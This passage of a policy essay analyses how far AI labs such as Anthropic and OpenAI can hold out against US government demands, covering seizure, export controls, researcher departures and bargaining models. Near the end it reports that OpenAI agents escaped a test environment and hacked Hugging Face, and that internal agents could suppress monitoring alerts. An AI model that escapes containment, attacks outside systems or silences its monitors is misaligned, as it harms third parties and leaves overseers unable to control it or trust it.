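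The Pentagon has also put pressure on Anthropic through its customers. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their systems by 1 September, according to an internal memo described in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

Most of these methods can slow a lab down but do little to improve a more obedient one. A government that delays chips for the best lab and gives them to a weaker one has to hope the weaker lab's researchers can close the gap.

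### Why a lab cannot easily leave

A lab under this sort of pressure might want to move abroad, but it can't take its data centres. Until recently Anthropic rented almost everything, and it spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that it will now sometimes buy the chips and equip centres that other companies run. This makes its computing cheaper but brings Anthropic closer to the position of Vernon's mining companies, which lost bargaining power once they had dug their mines.

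American export law would still apply to a lab that left. The United States requires licences for sales of its most advanced chips to many countries, and in June it extended export controls to two models. A lab that opened in Paris or Abu Dhabi might need American permission to take its weights there and buy the chips to run them. The new host would also have its own security agencies. Few countries have enough electricity and money for such a lab, and a lab that had fled once would find it hard to threaten to leave again.

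Foreign customers can leave more easily than the lab can. After the June shutdown, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that they might turn to suppliers in their own countries, although Europe had no good alternative. If they did, the lab would lose income and the United States would lose influence over the AI that other countries use.

### What a takeover would cost and what it would bring

The government could also take control of a lab outright. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that this might cost far less than the company's market value. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Taking 51% of a company's shares would cost about half as much as taking all of them. At Anthropic, the government might only need to take the special shares held by the founders and the trust, which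 together control the board and carry no claim on profits.

Porcaro accepts that the price would not be zero and that a court might be sceptical. After the 1952 steel ruling, a president who acted without Congress would also face an immediate court challenge. Ordinary shareholders could claim that the government had in effect taken their property too, but their case would be weaker if the government kept the business running. A judge might reject the discount entirely, reasoning that control of a $1.5 trillion company is worth a great deal to whoever seizes it. The trust's share alone might not be enough for control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them.

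If the courts let the takeover stand, the government would have Anthropic's weights, code, training data and offices on the first day. It would not get most of the data centres Anthropic uses, because cloud companies own them. It would inherit the contracts for them, including hundreds of billions of dollars in payments that it could not cancel.

The army could use the existing model at once without Anthropic's two exceptions, but the model might still refuse some tasks because of safeguards it learned in training. In jhallard's scenario, Claude declines to sort what look like intercepted American emails. Officials then have to order the lab to retrain it, and they need the lab's staff to do that.

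The government can replace the executives, but it can't make researchers stay or work hard. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. In the scenario, people first stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably from the teams that had to remove the safeguards, and managers are busy reorganising. Foreign staff are less free to go, since a worker on an H-1B visa usually has only 60 days after leaving a job to find another employer.

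New hires would not quickly restore what the lab had lost. Much of the knowledge is about which experiments to trust and how particular colleagues work together, and nobody has written it down. jhallard cites Meta, which offered researchers from rival labs tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leaders by early 2026.

How soon this would matter depends on how far ahead the lab was and how much it slowed down:

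months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (1 − speed relative to rivals)

Suppose the lab is three months ahead of its best rival when the government takes it.

| Speed after the takeover, compared with rivals | Months until the lead is gone | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 1.8 months ahead |
| 75% | 12 | Level |
| 50% | 6 | 3 months behind |

If the government seized a lab and researchers quit, it would still have a leading model, and in a war lasting weeks their departure would hardly matter. Over years of competition with China, though, the lab could become second-rate. The government would lose less if the researchers joined other American labs that also supply the Pentagon. But staff and investors at those labs, having seen the government seize one lab, might leave for fear that theirs would be next.

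The essay is a thought experiment written soon after the February dispute, and later events have weakened some of its premises. In jhallard's account, political risk scares off investors, and the lab then can't pay for the computing it has ordered and needs a government rescue. That would threaten a lab that depended on its next funding round. But since the essay was written, Anthropic has gone through a blacklisting and a forced shutdown of its best models and still completed the largest share sale in history. Pressure short of a takeover evidently does not set off the spiral in a rich lab. The case of Yandex suggests that when the state's allies do end up with the company, engineers who leave can still build something valuable elsewhere.

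### Whether staff will keep their bargaining power

Skilled people are the asset a state would find hardest to seize, but labs are trying to need fewer of them. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would fall apart if the government coerced it. A lab run by 15 executives who oversee automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. On this view, the government's best strategy is to wait until labs depend less on their researchers.

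If models could do most of the work of improving their successors, a government that seized a lab's weights would get much of its workforce too. Anthropic's own disclosures suggest this may happen soon. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. In November it said it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration that its safety policy defines as dramatic.

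Faster research also makes disruption more damaging. If all the labs' progress doubled in speed, a three-month lead would shrink to six weeks, and a lab that fell to half its rivals' pace would lose it in three months instead of six. No one knows whether the last few dozen researchers will become dispensable or matter more than ever. A lab that expects its staff to matter less has a reason to settle its terms with the government soon.

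### Money, letters and polls

Labs can also spend money on politics, but they are spending it against each other. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour such rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent much less on federal lobbyists in 2025, about $3 million.

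The two camps opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million, according to Gautam Mukunda's ThePrint column *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the money had an effect anyway, because every politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. That threat may protect labs from new regulation, but it does little to help a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon, since Hegseth is not elected.

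Employees give nothing up by signing a letter, and staff letters have influenced companies more than governments. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Both companies later signed agreements with the Pentagon. The 2018 protest at Google had worked partly because some protesters resigned. Executives can see from a letter how many people might leave, but they can discount it if nobody does.

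Public opinion does not clearly favour either side. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A lab that defies the Pentagon can appeal to people who doubt the government, and the Pentagon can appeal to people who doubt the companies, but many people doubt both. The survey predates the dispute over Claude, and someone who doubts that officials can regulate AI may still want the army to have the best model.

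## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Who gives way depends on more than what each side stands to lose. The Kremlin and the Chinese leadership accepted heavy losses to subdue a company, while the FBI stopped pressing Apple although it had little to lose from a longer court fight. Comparing eleven disputes suggests which other conditions matter.

| Case | Demand | State's substitute | Firm's exit | Independent courts | Visible to the public | Rival firms | Cost to the state | Outcome |
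|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel makers, 1952 | Give up control of the mills | None at that scale | None | Yes | Yes | United | A 53-day strike | Won in court, raised prices |
| Yukos, 2003–04 | Stay out of politics | Rosneft | None for oil fields | No | Partly | Stood aside | Capital outflow | Owner lost the company |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Hand over users' messages | Partial: cable taps | None | Yes, but secret | No | Unaware | Little | Complied |
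| Wells Fargo, 2008 | Take state capital | None | Little | Yes, but too slow | No | All complied | Little | Complied |
| HSBC, 2008 | Take state capital | Weaker banks took part | Most business abroad | Yes | Partly | Divided | Owned only weak banks | Refused |
| Apple, 2016 | Write software to unlock a phone | A hacking firm | Most revenue abroad | Yes | Yes | United | Lost a precedent | Never wrote it |
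| Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | Accept new rules; founder gives up control | Not needed | Little | No | Partly | Silent | Lost jobs and investment | Complied |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Drop two usage restrictions | Other labs | None, but many other customers | Yes, and they disagreed | Yes | Took over the work | Seven months of switching | Kept the limits, lost the customer |
| OpenAI and Google, 2026 | Allow all lawful uses | Each other | None, but many other customers | Yes, unused | Partly | Competed | Little | Agreed, OpenAI with some limits |
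| Anthropic and the Commerce Department, 2026 | Cut off foreign users | Not needed | None | Yes, but Anthropic did not sue | Yes | Not targeted | American users lost access | Complied for 18 days |
| Cryptography research, 2026 | Stop work | Not needed | None | Yes, unused | Not until December | Paused together, by some accounts | Possible loss of lead over China | Some or all complied |

### Which conditions go with holding out

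In four cases, firms avoided doing what the state asked: the steel makers, HSBC, Apple and Anthropic, which lost a customer in its dispute with the Pentagon. All of these firms operated in countries with independent courts, but so did the firms in five of the seven cases where the state got its way. Courts therefore make refusal possible but not likely.

The firm's ability to survive until a judge rules fits the record better. The steel mills kept running under their old managers, Apple faced no penalty unless a judge held it in contempt, HSBC earned most of its money elsewhere, and Anthropic got an injunction within weeks. Waiting was harder in the other three cases, where Yahoo faced a fine that doubled every week, Wells Fargo a phone call the next morning, and Anthropic in June an order that took effect within 90 minutes. This explanation fits all seven cases in which a firm with access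 to independent courts faced a penalty, but it comes from those cases, so the fit does not test it.

Whether a government has a substitute affects what happens to a firm that refuses more than how likely the firm is to refuse. The FBI stopped pressing Apple once it had a substitute, because it wanted one phone opened and did not care who opened it. Because the Pentagon had substitutes, it could drop Anthropic and then punish it. Only the steel makers owed their win to the state having no other supplier.

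Unity among rivals can help either side. The steel makers and Apple had their competitors' support and came out with their business intact, while Anthropic's competitors took its work. In the cryptography pause, unity probably helped the government, since each lab found it easier to stop if it thought the others had stopped.

The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Three of the four successful refusals were fully public, but a firm that decides to refuse has good reason to tell its customers, so the refusal may cause the publicity. Russians also knew that Yukos was under attack, and people around the world noticed when Fable 5 went offline.

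Harm to the state's own interests did not stop any government from acting, but it may have shortened the pressure in two cases. Beijing relaxed its campaign when growth slowed, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after American customers complained.

Both demands to hold AI back succeeded, at least in part. The bargaining model would predict this, because the state needed no engineering from the labs and the labs shared some of its worries. However, two cases from one year prove little.

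### What the record leaves out

Eleven cases are too few to calculate odds from. Four come from one year of one administration, and Anthropic is a party to three of those. More seriously, the public mostly hears about disputes that went badly enough to reach a court or a newspaper.

Suppose a government makes 100 demands, five become public fights, and the firms win three of them. The visible success rate is 60%. If the firms quietly refused 10 of the other 95 demands and complied with the rest, the true rate is 13%. If they quietly refused 60, it is 63%. The public record would look the same in either case, because an official who accepts a private refusal has no reason to announce it, and neither does a firm that privately gives in.

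Experts who followed the February dispute closely also misjudged it. On 2 March, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation a show of force that "will not stick". That prediction was right about the version that Judge Lin struck down but, so far, wrong about the one that still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion), the economics writer Noah Smith expected the two sides to reach an agreement, but they never did.

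### Five demands on an American lab

Suppose the federal government makes a demand of a leading American lab in the next year or two, outside a major war. The lab holds out if, six months later, it has not done in substance what the government asked. The percentages below are judgements based mainly on the disputes of 2026.

| Demand | Chance that the lab holds out | Likely price of holding out | Confidence |
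|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a usage restriction | 30% for a typical lab, 80% for one that has publicly staked its name on the limit | The customer that asked, and part of its contractors' business | Fairly high |
| Build a custom model without safeguards the lab considers essential | 50% | Lost contracts and a lawsuit over the Defense Production Act | Low |
| Delay a release | 10% | A shutdown order, with prison for wilful defiance | Fairly high |
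| Stop a line of research | 20% for a narrow field, 60% for a broad halt asked of one lab alone | Slower approvals and less goodwill, mostly out of sight | Low |
| Hand over weights or control | 75% | Years in court, with staff and customers leaving | Low |

**Usage restrictions.** Of the four labs known to have faced the Pentagon's demand, only Anthropic refused outright. That suggests a 25% chance that a lab would refuse, and OpenAI's partial limits justify a slightly higher estimate. Refusing has probably become riskier since September. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A lab in Anthropic's position has less to fear, because it has already lost the Pentagon's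 business.

A government would have to force a lab to build a custom model only if the model required removing a safeguard the lab would not give up willingly, since labs already build looser models for security agencies when they choose to. The work takes months, which gives a judge time to intervene, and engineers may resign. The government would probably go to a more willing lab instead, so the refusal would change little. The law is unsettled, so the estimate of the lab's bargaining power could be far off in either direction.

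Anthropic obeyed the June export order at once, and OpenAI limited its next launch after a request. A lab can hardly dispute whether to obey an export order while it is in force, but it can argue about how long a release should be delayed. Anthropic's model was available again in less than three weeks.

Even the best evidence on halting research is uncertain, because press accounts of the cryptography pause conflict. Officials would also struggle to check whether a lab had complied, since it could stop the project with the obvious name and let a team elsewhere continue the work. Unlike a pause on one project, a broad halt would threaten the lab's survival if its rivals carried on, so the lab would have reason to fight it unless the government asked all the labs to stop.

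**Weights or control.** Anthropic has already installed models on classified networks, where it cannot see how the military uses them. The steel ruling and the threat of resignations both help the lab resist the harder demands, which are for weights without any terms or for command of the company. Milder forms of control would be easier for the government to get. Intel agreed to sell it a tenth of the company within fifteen days of a presidential attack on its chief executive, so a lab's chance of refusing a small stake is probably closer to 40%.

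Officials have less reason to seize a model if they can download a good enough one, as the Chinese army can with DeepSeek's. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, considers such open models the easiest for a state to control. He also claimed that open models had caught up with commercial ones, but the NSA's reported interest in Mythos contradicts this. He also wrote that the leading open reasoning models were mostly Chinese, which would make the Pentagon hesitate to use them.

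A lab can have a better chance of holding out against a severe demand than a milder one. Its chance is lowest when the government wants a release delayed, because officials need only the lab's inaction and can punish defiance at once. A typical lab's chance is highest against a takeover, because officials need judges to agree and researchers to stay. In a major war, all of these chances should be much lower, perhaps by half. The appeals court cited an active conflict when it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, and Congress could pass new powers within days.

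### Courts, elections and a divided state

Russia is a poor guide to seizure in a country with courts, elections and powerful states. Putin could use prosecutors, tax inspectors and television channels against one owner at the same time, and no judge would stop him. The 75% figure depends on American presidents lacking that power.

American judges do not protect labs consistently, though. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that President Biden appointed Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, and that Trump appointed Judge Katsas, who wrote the September opinion against it. But Judge Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee, so party does not fully explain the rulings. Elections help a lab too, because a company with enough money can wait for the next administration. They may also make officials more careful.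 One reader of Noahpinion pointed out that a Democratic president could use the same designation against SpaceX, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril.

A lab can find allies within a divided government. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes how 36 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in November 2025 not to override state AI laws. State safety laws could strengthen a lab's position in federal negotiations, since the lab could say that state law forbids what an official wants. This argument has limits, because a valid federal order overrides a conflicting state law.

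The same division also gives labs more opponents. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had joined that letter, sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and adults. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not protect it from any of these lawsuits.

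OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Russian owners had a similar complaint, since almost all of them could have faced the charges that ruined Khodorkovsky. But Bonta has to prove his case, OpenAI can appeal, and nobody is proposing to give the company to a competitor. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta described the hack as one of "80 known incidents", so he is also alleging a pattern.

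Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lab whose safety policy calls for frank public reports therefore gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Its lawyers may advise it to publish less, even though Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency.

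The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened its own investigation in the summer, and in October a spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to both Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each 50-page subpoena asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

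The timing fits Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for a grudge is mixed because the probe also covers OpenAI, and the agency told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Whatever the motive, Anthropic told investors that the probe could force it to change the design of its models. A consumer protection case could therefore change a safety policy without any request from the military.

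Suppose six federal agencies and state governments each have a 10% chance of moving against a lab in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, compared with 10% if the lab faced only one. Each could do much less damage than the Kremlin could. An American lab should therefore expect a low risk of losing everything but frequent, bearable attacks that make every refusal more damaging to it.

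### Weapon-grade technology in private hands

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks the legal details matter little in the long run. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written in the days after the designation, he calls international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. He argues that outcomes depend on power, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson argues, a company that tries to dictate terms to the military is building a rival centre of power, which no government will tolerate. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

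This argument would apply equally to a dictatorship, so it is separate from the argument that elected leaders should control the military, which Thompson also accepts. Smith agrees and puts it in terms of the state's monopoly on force. Americans may own guns but not working tanks, and he sees no option besides submitting to the state or overthrowing it.

Dean Ball had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to EconTalk (2026), a podcast that interviewed him in March. His essay on the designation, *Clawed*, which Noahpinion quotes at length, concedes that the military probably should not accept such limits from a supplier. But two administrations had accepted them, and he argues that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say why. By threatening the whole company, the Pentagon told every investor, in his words, "do business on our terms,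 or we will end your business". He considers that an attack on private property itself.

Thompson and Smith leave out a third option, Ball's remedy, which is close to what the courts have so far allowed. Anthropic neither submitted nor collapsed. It lost the Pentagon as a customer, kept its limits and sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Thompson can fairly answer that his claim was about where things are heading, since he accepted that current models do not rival the American military. The June order, the NSA's reviews and the cryptography pause support him, because officials intervened most firmly where a model came closest to being a weapon.

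The history of nuclear technology suggests a milder outcome for AI labs than destruction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of bomb material, and in 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors under licence. Private contractors still operate the American weapons laboratories. The state alone decides on the weapons' use, while companies do much of the work and profit from it. An AI lab that became such a licensed contractor would survive, but it would lose the power to forbid military uses.

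Thompson's argument therefore barely changes the estimates for the next year or two, but it lowers the longer-term ones, most of all for weights and control. If officials came to believe that a lab held something as decisive as a nuclear weapon, the lab's chance of keeping control would be closer to 40% than 75%, and Congress would probably give the president the legal authority that Truman lacked.

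### Automated research and the motive to act early

If AI soon does most AI research, the leading labs could pull away from everyone else, including the government. The labs may therefore have a reason to stall now and bargain later, when they expect to be stronger. But officials can make the same forecast, so they may act before the labs gain that advantage.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a similar problem between countries. Rivals of the United States might attack early if they expect American AI to make it dominant, because any promise of good behaviour it makes now would have to hold once it is much stronger. They call this the power shift problem and cite Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that it can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides have complete information about each other. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders change,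 and their aims change once they have the chance to dominate.

The same logic applies between a government and a lab. Suppose a lab produces 100 a year and the government cares about the next two years. If the government takes over the lab now, staff leave and it gets only 60 a year, or 120 in total. If it waits, the lab can offer it at most 100 this year, and next year the lab will be so strong that the government can get only 10. Waiting is worth at most 110, so the government takes over, although this wastes 40 a year.

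Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the government 65 in each year, leaving it with 130 in total and the lab with 70. But the government knows that the lab would have no reason to pay next year. This problem arises because the government loses its bargaining power so quickly. If it could still get 30 next year, waiting would be worth up to 130 and it would have no reason to act now.

Automation also makes a takeover more rewarding, because the government would depend less on researchers who might resign. If it could get 80 a year from a seized lab, it would gain 160 over two years by acting now, and the lab would have to offer more than 80 each year to prevent a takeover.

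A lab could reduce the danger by making its promises harder to break. Patell and Guest doubt that public pledges are enough when the gain from breaking them is enormous. They think measures that remove the option are more convincing, though difficult to design. For a lab, that might mean giving outside evaluators permanent access, or a law that lets the government block dangerous training runs. Amodei has asked Congress for something similar. With such measures, the lab gives up some of the independence it wants to protect.

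Labs benefit when officials are unsure how powerful a lab could become. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who doubts that AI will bring dominance needs less reassurance, and the same should hold for officials who doubt that one lab will pull away from the others. But Anthropic has told investors that its research may be about to accelerate dramatically, which gives officials less reason for such doubt. A lab that expects to be much stronger in two years should therefore expect its most dangerous negotiations before then.
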